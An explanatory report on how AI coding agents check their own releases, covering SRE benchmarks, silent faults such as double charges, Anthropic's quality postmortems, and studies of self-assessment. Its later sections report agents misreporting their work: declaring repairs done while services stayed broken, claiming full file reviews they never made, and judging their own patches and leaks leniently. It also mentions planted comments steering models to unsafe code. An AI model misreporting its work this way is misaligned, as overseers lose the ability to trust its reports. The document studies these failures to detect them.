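Repairs almost always failed. No method fixed more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, which it did three times. The agents usually acted on a faulty service but chose the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults that were never fixed. As faults accumulated, most agents wrote many more incident reports but took few extra actions.

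Slow decisions made this worse. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service that was trying to start from a version that didn't exist. A rollback would have fixed it, but Claude Code first made two useless configuration changes and tried a third that the test system rejected. It finally rolled back two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late. When Keep-agent faced the same type of fault in another application, it rolled back within about three minutes and the service recovered.

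An agent that repairs almost nothing can still affect customers. With Codex using Kimi K2.5, 32% more requests failed or were slow than when nobody intervened, while with Codex using GPT-5.6 Luna, 14% fewer did. Each application had only one run without an agent, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Results with fewer faults

The repair rate was much higher when agents had fewer faults to deal with. Tian and colleagues also tested ReAct with Kimi K2.5 in short runs where each fault stayed active until the end.

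| Faults in the run | Repaired | Repaired after correct identification and diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

Part of the improvement comes from the extra time, since an agent in a full run has at most twelve minutes before a fault disappears. Claude Code took a median of about six minutes to report a fault it identified. The short runs also differed in other ways, so they don't show how much the number of faults matters by itself. But a single release is much more like a run with five faults than one with 60.

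The low scores may also understate what agents can do, because Tian and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. They chose these models because they are cheap enough to process large numbers of alerts, and kept each run under $8. Weak models can't fully explain the low scores, though. With Stratus, Kimi K2.5 repaired 40.4% of the problems in SREGym, where it had up to half an hour to deal with a single incident.

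A diagnosis gets no credit if it describes the right cause in words that the benchmark doesn't list. Scores also depend heavily on which faults a run includes. On the same application, ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 with three different fault schedules, so a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Confirming recovery

Agents' ability to tell whether a repair worked is the skill researchers have measured least. In SRE-Marathon, the agent reports whether it has resolved an incident, but that report doesn't affect the score. The benchmark instead tests the repair by checking that the symptoms have gone and stay away until the fault is due to end.

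SREGym gives indirect evidence, because its agents decide for themselves when a repair is finished. Claude Code failed to repair the system in 24.4% of runs without noise. Some of those runs may have reached the time limit, but in the rest the agent submitted its work while the system was still broken.

Agents sometimes recognise that a repair hasn't worked. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try again. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when the diagnosis was right. With noise, the average after a wrong diagnosis fell to 1.6, and the repair success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Clark and colleagues found that Stratus often ran out of time in the noisy runs because it had much more to investigate.

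A cleared alert is weak evidence of recovery. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that just keeps restarting services can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems on ITBench, an older benchmark. The restarts clear the alert without fixing the fault. After a rollback, the checkout agent should confirm that customers' payments succeed at their usual rate and keep watching long enough to see whether the timeouts return.

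### Agents that know what they changed

None of these studies tests an agent on its own release. An agent checking its own release has the diff, knows exactly when the change went out, and can compare a canary with a control. The agents in SRE-Marathon had to separate many faults without this help. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. A good control removes much of this ambiguity, so an agent checking its own change may do considerably better than the benchmark scores suggest.

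Other differences could make an agent do worse when it checks its own change. If it settles on the first plausible explanation, it might blame its change for an outage elsewhere, or blame the provider for a fault in its own code, especially if it is biased towards its own work.

The benchmarks are also weighted towards faults that telemetry can reveal. Tian and colleagues accepted a faulty code or configuration change only if it produced a recognisable log message and also caused either a restart, at least four server errors a minute, or at least ten new error messages a minute. A change that charged customers the wrong amount without causing errors or a restart would not have qualified.

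A direct test would have agents write and release many changes, some with known faults, and count how many bad releases they caught and how many good ones they rolled back. An agent that hadn't written the code would also check the same telemetry, to measure whether being the author helps or hurts.

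## Faults that leave logs, timings and error rates normal

Many real faults produce none of the visible symptoms that the benchmarks rely on. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, sampled bug reports from nine widely used databases, file systems and similar programs that run across many machines. On average, 39% of production failures were silent, meaning the system did not behave as guaranteed but gave no explicit error. Developers assigned one of the two highest priorities to 45% of the silent failures studied in depth, compared with 23% of all sampled failures.

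*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 53% of verifiable public incidents in AI systems were silent. Both figures leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, notes that engineers mostly find and fix the faults their monitoring can detect. The true share of silent faults may therefore be higher.

### Double charges that lower the error rate

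The retry change to the checkout service treats a timed-out payment as failed, so it charges customers twice if the provider took the first payment but answered too late. At full traffic, one payment a second times out, or 3,600 an hour. If half of those payments had gone through, the retries would cause 1,800 double charges an hour. The canary, with 1% of the traffic, would cause 18 an hour.

The error rate falls almost to zero. If timeouts are independent, all three attempts fail for only one request in a billion, or about one every 12 days at full traffic. The p99 latency doesn't change.

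Better statistics only make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion. With the sequential test for failure counts described earlier, the agent could conclude that the canary has fewer failures than the control once the control has eight and the canary none. This takes about 13 minutes on average, by which time about four customers have paid twice. The canary does have fewer failures, but half of the improvement consists of double charges.

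Reading individual traces wouldn't help either. The trace shows a first call with no answer and a second that succeeds, whether the retry charged the customer twice or completed a payment that had failed the first time. Only the payment provider's records show which happened.

With many payment providers, the standard solution is for the shop to attach a unique identifier to each payment and send the same one with every retry, so the provider recognises the repeat and charges only once. An agent that had thought of duplicate charges would probably have done this when it wrote the code.

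### Why telemetry misses some faults

A double charge is a wrong result that the system counts as a success. Other faults stay out of the telemetry for different reasons.

| Reason | Possible fault in the checkout service | Why the metrics look normal |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result counts as a success | A customer pays twice | The order completes |
| Nobody has used a security hole yet | The retry code writes card numbers to the log | Writing them causes no error |
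| The canary never met a rare path | Retries fail for orders paid partly by gift card | No such payment timed out during the trial |
| Damage builds up slowly | Each retry leaves a little memory in use | The server has enough spare memory for days |
| Work stops happening | The job that emails receipts no longer starts | A job that doesn't run can't fail |
| The code records nothing | The code catches an error and carries on | No log message or count exists |

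Lou and colleagues describe a wrong result of this kind in Kafka, a program that passes messages between other programs. Kafka should report success only after it has stored enough copies of a message. In this case, a server changed roles twice and lost some messages whose senders had received success responses. An error would have done less harm because the senders could have tried again.

A security hole may produce nothing to record until someone exploits it. A bug in HDFS, a file system for large amounts of data, interfered with the access permissions that new files should have inherited, even though the administrators had set the option correctly. A larger canary release is unlikely to expose such a fault. The agent has to try something the system should refuse, such as opening another customer's order.

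More traffic helps with rare paths, but the canary may not get enough of it. If one request in a million takes a faulty path, the checkout canary has a 96% chance of receiving no such request in an hour. At full traffic, the service would receive three or four an hour. Other paths depend on events rather than on the number of requests. Maintenance operations, such as upgrades, triggered 23% of the failures that Lou and colleagues studied. One bug in ZooKeeper, which helps programs on different machines coordinate, went unnoticed for six years because it appeared only when a server's clock changed unexpectedly.

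Slow damage can begin after a release has passed every check. HDFS stores copies of each block of data on different racks of machines, so the data survives if one rack fails. In one case it placed the copies correctly, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on a single rack. Reads would have worked normally until that rack failed. In 40% of the failures studied, the system met its guarantees at first and violated them later.

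When work stops, people have to notice that something is missing, which is hard. In the incident at Anthropic that Claude traced to a feature flag, roughly 44 tests on a new service had been missing for at least ten hours when a colleague reported the problem. An error rate returned to normal after the repair, so it had apparently been abnormal before, but the colleague's message started the investigation. While the tests were missing, any fault they would have caught could have gone undetected.

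Code that records nothing can mislead people for much longer. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs with Claude's help. The system had 827 automatic checks on its own condition, but 67 of them had run empty code for months, and passed every time, because their instructions were in a field that the checking program didn't read.

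The 60-day incident was a failing backup. The operating system was blocking both access to the backup disk and the commands Wu used to investigate. Those commands returned nothing, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal.

A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the incidents. This figure is approximate and comes from one system with one operator, and Wu left out any fault that the tests caught before it became silent. Still, the system's 4,286 unit tests kept passing through most of the incidents.

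### Anthropic's reviews of drops in Claude's quality

A fault can make a language model's answers worse without slowing them down, and the server will still record them as successes. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

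The other two faults appeared in late August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic removed it after eight days. The other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. A workaround had been hiding its cause until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had already fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic began removing this fault after about ten days but took longer to remove it from every model.

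Benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The three faults also had different symptoms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), posted on its status page, says that detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs.

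An agent checking the routing change of 29 August would probably have measured whether the servers were sharing the load properly. But the harm came from an older fault that the change had spread to many more requests, and finding it required checking the answers themselves.

Three more changes lowered quality in spring 2026, this time in the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and the evidence Anthropic had before each release.

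| Change | Intended benefit | Time live | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | 34 days, from 4 March | Slightly worse results on most tasks, but much faster |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Lower cost when users return | 15 days, from 26 March | Passed code reviews and tests |
| Limits on the length of replies | Less text | 4 days, from 16 April | No decline in the chosen evaluations |

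Each change was meant to reduce time, cost or length, which software can measure easily, but it harmed the quality of Claude's work, which is much harder to measure. Anthropic reversed the first change after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

The second change was supposed to make Claude Code delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding its cause took more than a week.

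The fault showed up indirectly in costs. Deleting the reasoning meant that later requests couldn't use the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually quickly. An agent that had measured the cost of whole sessions, rather than just the first request after a break, might have found that the change was raising costs instead of lowering them as intended.

Anthropic later tested whether its automated code reviewer would have found the bug. The reviewer found it with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. The test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, so it is weak evidence of how often such a review would work. But it shows that a model could find the fault from the code alone.

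Anthropic found the effect of the length limits by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the limits immediately. Measuring quality can therefore detect such faults if the evaluations cover the right tasks.

User complaints reveal these faults more slowly. In early March, Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Almost seven weeks passed between the first change and the last fix. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed the problem was their own. Users who blame their own instructions are unlikely to report a fault in the product.

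### Checking results instead of errors

A team can catch more silent faults by checking what customers received. For the checkout service, the obvious measure is the number of charges per order, which should be exactly one. But if the agent counts charges in the shop's database, and the database stores only the payment that succeeded, the count will be one even for orders that a customer paid for twice.

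The provider's records contain the extra charges, but comparing the average number of payments per order in the canary and the control would not reveal them. In an hour, the canary completes 36,000 orders and the provider takes 36,018 payments, or 1.0005 per order. The control, which runs the old version, has the same ratio, because 18 of its customers are charged without the provider's answer arriving, so they see an error and get no order. The agent should instead count completed orders with more than one payment. There are 18 in the canary and none in the control, as long as a customer who tries again gets a new order number.

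Reconciliation goes further by matching two separately kept records line by line, such as the shop's orders and the provider's payments. Logs can't replace this comparison. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) points out that logs are noisy and lack information about changes in the state of resources. The checkout log can record that the service sent a payment request, but not whether the provider took the money.

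The main drawback of reconciliation is delay. If the provider sends its list of payments once a day, a full release could cause 43,200 double charges before anyone compares the records. Keeping the change in the canary until the first comparison would limit the double charges to 432.

Automatic corrections can introduce new errors. Wu wrote a program that compares the jobs that should exist with those actually scheduled and adds any that are missing. A bug made it create the same duplicate entry three times, so Wu restricted that check to reporting differences. A checkout agent that issued refunds automatically could similarly refund the same customer twice.

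A team can also make test purchases whose correct result is known, for example by buying a product with its own card and checking that the provider charges it only once. But in production, only one purchase in 2,000 would time out after the payment had gone through, so an agent making one test purchase a minute would wait 33 hours on average to see a double charge. In staging, the agent could find the fault on the first attempt with a simulated provider that takes the payment and then doesn't respond, but an agent that believes a timeout means no payment has no reason to build one.

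Anthropic's evaluations are test transactions in this sense. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would make them more sensitive and run them continuously on its production systems, where they could catch routing errors. The following spring, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems. One appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a quick test would miss it.

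An alert on missing activity is usually the best way to detect that work has stopped. A team could compare the number of tests that run each day with the number it expects, but a new service like the one at Anthropic has little history on which to base that number. Comparing the tests that ran with a list of those that should have run is safer. Wu's monitoring program regularly updates a file, and a separate job raises an alarm if the file gets too old.

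The alarm also has to work while the system is failing. When the program that carries messages for Wu's assistant was down for nine hours, three alarms failed. One came while the system was suppressing alerts, another only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking. Wu now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. The 67 empty checks were discovered when a new check passed a test it should have failed. The checkout agent could test its alert in the same way, by adding a fake duplicate payment to the staging records and seeing whether the alert arrives.

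*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes T2C, a tool that can also turn existing tests into checks on live traffic. It takes the expected result from a test and replaces the sample values with values from production. For example, a test that one sample order leads to one charge could become a check that every order leads to one charge. T2C produced working checks from 672 tests in four systems. The researchers reproduced 20 real silent failures, and the checks caught 15, with a median delay of 0.188 seconds.

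Oathkeeper, an earlier tool by Lou and colleagues, learns rules from the tests that developers add after fixing a bug. It caught six of seven silent failures and reduced the number of requests the systems could handle by only 1.27% on average. Both results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and the systems already had hundreds or thousands of tests to learn from, while a young product may have few useful ones.

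Some teams make silent faults visible with checks that stop the program when it breaks an internal rule. The database MongoDB runs many of these checks in production, and only 20% of its sampled failures were silent, the lowest share of the nine systems. One system isn't enough evidence that the checks caused the low share. MongoDB's checks have occasionally caused crashes for users, but its developers prefer fixing the underlying bugs to turning them off. A shop might prefer an alert to a crash, since stopping the whole checkout service over one double charge would usually cost more than the refund.

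### When the author misread the request

All these remedies depend on someone knowing what the right result is. Suppose the shop asked the agent to reduce payment failures so that more customers could buy without trouble, and the agent took this to mean reducing failed calls. It would log each attempt, count the calls that eventually succeed and raise an alert if any payment needed more than three attempts, but none of these checks would detect the double charges.

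The agent's tests would contain the same misunderstanding. The unit test that expects exactly three attempts uses a mock payment provider that charges nothing when it fails. If a tool like T2C turned that test into a check on live traffic, the check would confirm the number of attempts and pass despite the double charges.

Wu describes a case in which the code and its tests shared a mistake. A function looked for a file in three places, but the release process had put it somewhere else. For five days, the function silently fell back to an unfiltered mode. Its tests passed because they arranged their sample files according to the same wrong assumption. In a later incident, the user received three messages instead of four, but 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the real program never produced.

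More tests of the same kind may not help. Lou and colleagues found that an existing test already covered the broken behaviour in 73% of the silent failures they studied. Those tests often used only one configuration or timing, or left out an operation needed to trigger the fault. In more than half of the cases, though, other tests in the same suite had similar triggering conditions. Copying a single line from another test would have exposed one HDFS bug. An agent could try many such combinations with little effort, as long as the tests check the right result.

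An agent that chooses its checks from the diff may also monitor only what the new code is supposed to do and miss damage to older behaviour. In 68% of the failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the system violated a guarantee that dated from its first stable release. Some of these bugs had been present for years, but others came from a new feature or a rewrite that interfered with something old.

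Adding a check after each incident mostly protects teams from faults they have already seen. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to monitor the relevant part of the system.

A coding agent can draw on faults that other companies have described. Payment engineers know well the danger of retrying after a timeout, so a capable agent may add a unique identifier without being told. It is much less likely to guess a rule specific to one shop, such as a promise not to charge customers until their goods leave the warehouse. If the request doesn't mention that promise, the agent will probably leave it out of both the code and the checks.

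## How reliably agents judge and report on their own work

An agent can have the right evidence and still mislead its team. It may judge its own change too leniently, for instance by dismissing a new type of error in the checkout logs as noise. It may also claim to have checked more than it did, for instance by saying it watched the logs for an hour when it ran only one search. These failures can occur separately, so fixing one may not fix the other.

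### How models rate their own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. The study used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one test, a model received a bug report and the relevant files from an open-source project, wrote a patch, and rated on a ten-point scale how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's tests then determined whether the patch worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

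The model rated each patch under three conditions. In the first, it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In the second, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, used for comparison, the user presented the patch in a new conversation that didn't show how it was produced. The patch stayed the same, so any difference in the ratings came from how the model encountered it.

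Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who tosses a coin scores 0.5. GPT-5 got these results on its own patches:

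| Where GPT-5 rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| In a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same turn, right after writing it | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

An AUROC of 0.89 is still good, but GPT-5 made about eleven times as many ranking errors as in a fresh context. It also raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, so a release check using a pass mark chosen for the fresh context would let more bad patches through.

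The effect on security was larger. The researchers planted code comments, written as if by a maintainer, with instructions to use unsafe practices such as running commands insecurely. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether the team should approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve these patches when it judged its own work in the original conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

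Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Models may also be poor at recognising their own code without such a label. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested how models identify their own solutions and found that most picked the longer of two programs. Their accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often their own program was the longer one.

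Putting the patch in the model's own part of the conversation wasn't enough to cause the bias either. When Khullar and colleagues presented GPT-5's patches to Claude Sonnet 4 as if Claude had written them, Claude's AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch and also saw it presented as its own earlier work. Nobody has yet established the mechanism.

A team that wants to test its agent's self-checks before relying on them needs to use changes that the agent has just written. If it uses a stored collection of bugs written by people or other models, it could measure 0.99 and miss the drop to 0.89.

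The researchers found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated a patch's risk did not consistently reduce the bias.

### From patches to telemetry

These results may not carry over exactly to today's release checks. None of the models in the study judged telemetry, and the newest date from August 2025. They judged short patches within a turn or two, while a coding agent may work for hours before it releases anything.

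This kind of bias affects counts less easily than opinions. If the checkout agent has committed to rolling back when the evidence ratio for failures reaches 20, a bias toward the retry code can't change the ratio. But the agent still has to decide whether an unfamiliar log message is related to its change, or whether a slow minute was a blip. Those decisions resemble the ratings in the study, so they are where leniency is most likely to affect the result.

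*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from current models. It tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks in which an agent has to repair a running application under continuous traffic. The agent has an hour, can query metrics and logs, and decides for itself when the repair is complete. A program then measures the service for three minutes under fresh traffic and checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The best configuration passed about 64% of the time.

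Agents often stopped too soon. In 756 failed runs, the agent declared the repair complete while the service was still outside its normal limits. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those they declared the repair complete. Only 15 of the 595 runs passed.

Some agents stopped too soon even after making the right repair. In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the researchers' solution, but 340 of these runs failed only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still draining or a restart was in progress. More often, the original fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent hadn't cleaned up. The checkout agent could make the same mistake by rolling back its retries and reporting success while the payment provider was still working through old calls.

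Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would check its repair too hastily. In a modified task, a separate process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the problem resolved after a single test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. In the other six, it correctly reported that the problem remained. On the unmodified task, the agent made the repair and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. This was a small test of one configuration, but it shows how an accurate observation can support a false conclusion.

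Here too, extra reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average cost of a run more than doubled.

These agents judged their own repairs, but the researchers didn't ask an uninvolved agent to judge the same ones. The results are good evidence that agents declare success too soon, but they don't show how much of that comes from judging their own work, since an uninvolved agent might have stopped just as early.

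### Claimed success and verified success

A simple way to measure false confidence is to count how often an agent claims success and then check its work by hand. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, using 35 tasks in which an agent had to install a software analysis tool, such as a bug finder, and run it on a real project. The researchers then reran the agent's set-up and compared its output with a reference they had prepared. The table gives some of their results.

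| Agent | Model | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| RAG-Agent | Gemini-3-Flash | 93% | 23% |
| ExecutionAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | 86% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

The claimed rates are averages over three runs and the verified rates come from one, so a gap of a few points means little. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards. But the large gaps arose because agents stopped after confirming that the tool could print its version number or after running it on a toy file. An agent checking a release would make the same mistake if it confirmed only that the new server answers a health check.

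Agents can also mistake success for failure. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent produced valid warnings about a project but never recognised its success, because a stale status message led it to conclude that its environment had failed.

Stronger models also overestimate work that they have tested on too few cases. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete agents from written requirements, with two example cases to practise on. Runs that finished development with a score of 90 or more out of 100 produced agents that averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. The example cases covered only a small part of the requirement, just as an hour of healthy traffic covers only a small part of what a checkout service must handle.

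Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' final reports with the records. They found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed completion. In one case, the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. A team therefore has better reason to believe an agent when it admits failure than when it claims success, although with only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as about 14% by the rule of three.

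### Reviews that leave files unread

Some false reports are about what the agent checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks and recorded every tool call to see which files each agent had opened. All the files for a task fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent.

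Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the user. In about two thirds of the misleading reports, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in the rest it didn't mention the unread files. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

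The task closest to self-verification is a release check on a payments service, in which the agent reads 221 files and decides whether the team should ship. The researchers planted four defects, including one that let a caller submit a transfer before the service checked the caller's authority. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the defect it missed.

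Another agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, misled its user without saying anything false. It truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and it had left 85 files unopened. In a third run, Claude Opus 5 openly said that it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the others for particular patterns. It missed two of the four defects, although it had read the files that contained them. Reporting a review's scope honestly helps the team see where to look next, but doesn't make the review thorough.

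Across all five tasks, agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they opened every file. Most of this difference probably comes from the unread files rather than the false claims, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. They missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted incomplete coverage, but a false claim gives the team no reason to look for what the agent missed.

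Agents can read more files by dividing the work among subagents, which are other agents they start and direct. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of the runs and banned them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The main agent may have known less about what its subagents had skipped. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

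The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that training is partly to blame, because a grader who sees only the final report may reward one that looks complete over one that admits a gap. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and said it reduced such claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

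These rates don't describe everyday work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding on purpose after smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of a narrower kind of false claim on short repair tasks. In 22 to 32 of 510 runs, or about 4% to 6%, the agent marked its work as verified without a relevant check after the last code change. Watching a release is probably closer to the long reviews, because it involves hours of repetitive reading and nobody can see at a glance what the agent skipped.

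### False claims in real work reports

Benchmarks use set tasks, so agents could behave better or worse in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. They compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports had two or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support, even if it was an honest mistake.

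The researchers also classified, by type, 339 other such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. More than two thirds overstated what the work had achieved. In 16.5% of the 339, the agent treated a real but partial check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin on its own, with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. The checkout agent would make the same mistake if it offered its unit test with a simulated provider as proof that customers can pay.

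In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from the old version, which was still running. The new build hadn't started. An agent that queried the overall error rate at that moment would have found nothing wrong, because it would have been measuring the code it meant to replace.

In another case, the agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered the output down to a summary line, which showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. A log search can fail in the same way. If the checkout service records a timeout as a warning, a search for "error" won't find it.

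After a user challenged an agent's report, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though half the cases took less than six minutes. In production, more harm may occur before anyone objects, while the team believes a fix is live.

The sample comes from developers who agreed to publish their sessions, so the rate inside companies could differ. The researchers left some claims unresolved because the records were incomplete, and counted none of these as unfaithful.

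### Checking reports against the records

Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to find such claims automatically. It gives GPT-6 Astra the full report, the records of the work before it, and guidance based on the types of false claim the researchers had found. The model picks out each statement that the records could confirm or refute, checks it against them, and returns a verdict with its evidence. The program leaves out everything that happened after the report, so a user's later complaint can't reveal which claims were false.

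The researchers tested the detector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The same model did much better with the detector's instructions, probably because they specified what to look for. It still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. Some of its false alarms resulted from a strict standard of evidence. For instance, it flagged an agent's inference that an installation command had created its usual file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

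Such a detector would work well on release reports, because the agent's records already contain its queries and their results. It could catch an agent that claimed to have watched for an hour when it had run only one search. But it compares the report only with what the agent saw. If the checkout agent reports that the canary's timeouts fell almost to zero, that claim matches what it saw, even though some customers have paid twice.

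Yang and colleagues also warn against using an imperfect detector carelessly in training. An agent rewarded for passing the detector might learn to evade it instead of reporting accurately, and one rewarded only for making no false claims might leave out real progress.

### What "I saw no errors" should put on record

Suppose the checkout agent reports, "I watched the logs and saw no errors." This may be true and still be very weak evidence that the change works. To judge the report, the team needs the queries the agent ran, the period they covered, and the traffic the new version served in that time.

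The record should contain the exact text of each query and the number of results, because an empty result can mean either a healthy service or a bad search. The agent can tell these apart by running the same query on the control, where the old version should produce about 36 timeouts in an hour. If the search finds none there either, the query is faulty, and an empty result for the canary is not evidence that it is healthy.

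The observation period needs a defined start and end, and it should start after the new version has begun serving customers. The agent should also record every check it made of the data, including those it decided to ignore. Otherwise, it could check 20 times and report only the one that looked good. In the trap that Fu and colleagues set, a record of the period would have made the weakness obvious, because the whole observation was one successful write within a second.

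The team needs to know the identifier of the version that served the traffic, how many requests it served, and any important cases those requests didn't cover. Seeing no errors in 36,000 requests is much stronger evidence than seeing none in ten. But if the payment provider worked normally throughout, even 36,000 requests would reveal little about how the retries behave when the provider fails.

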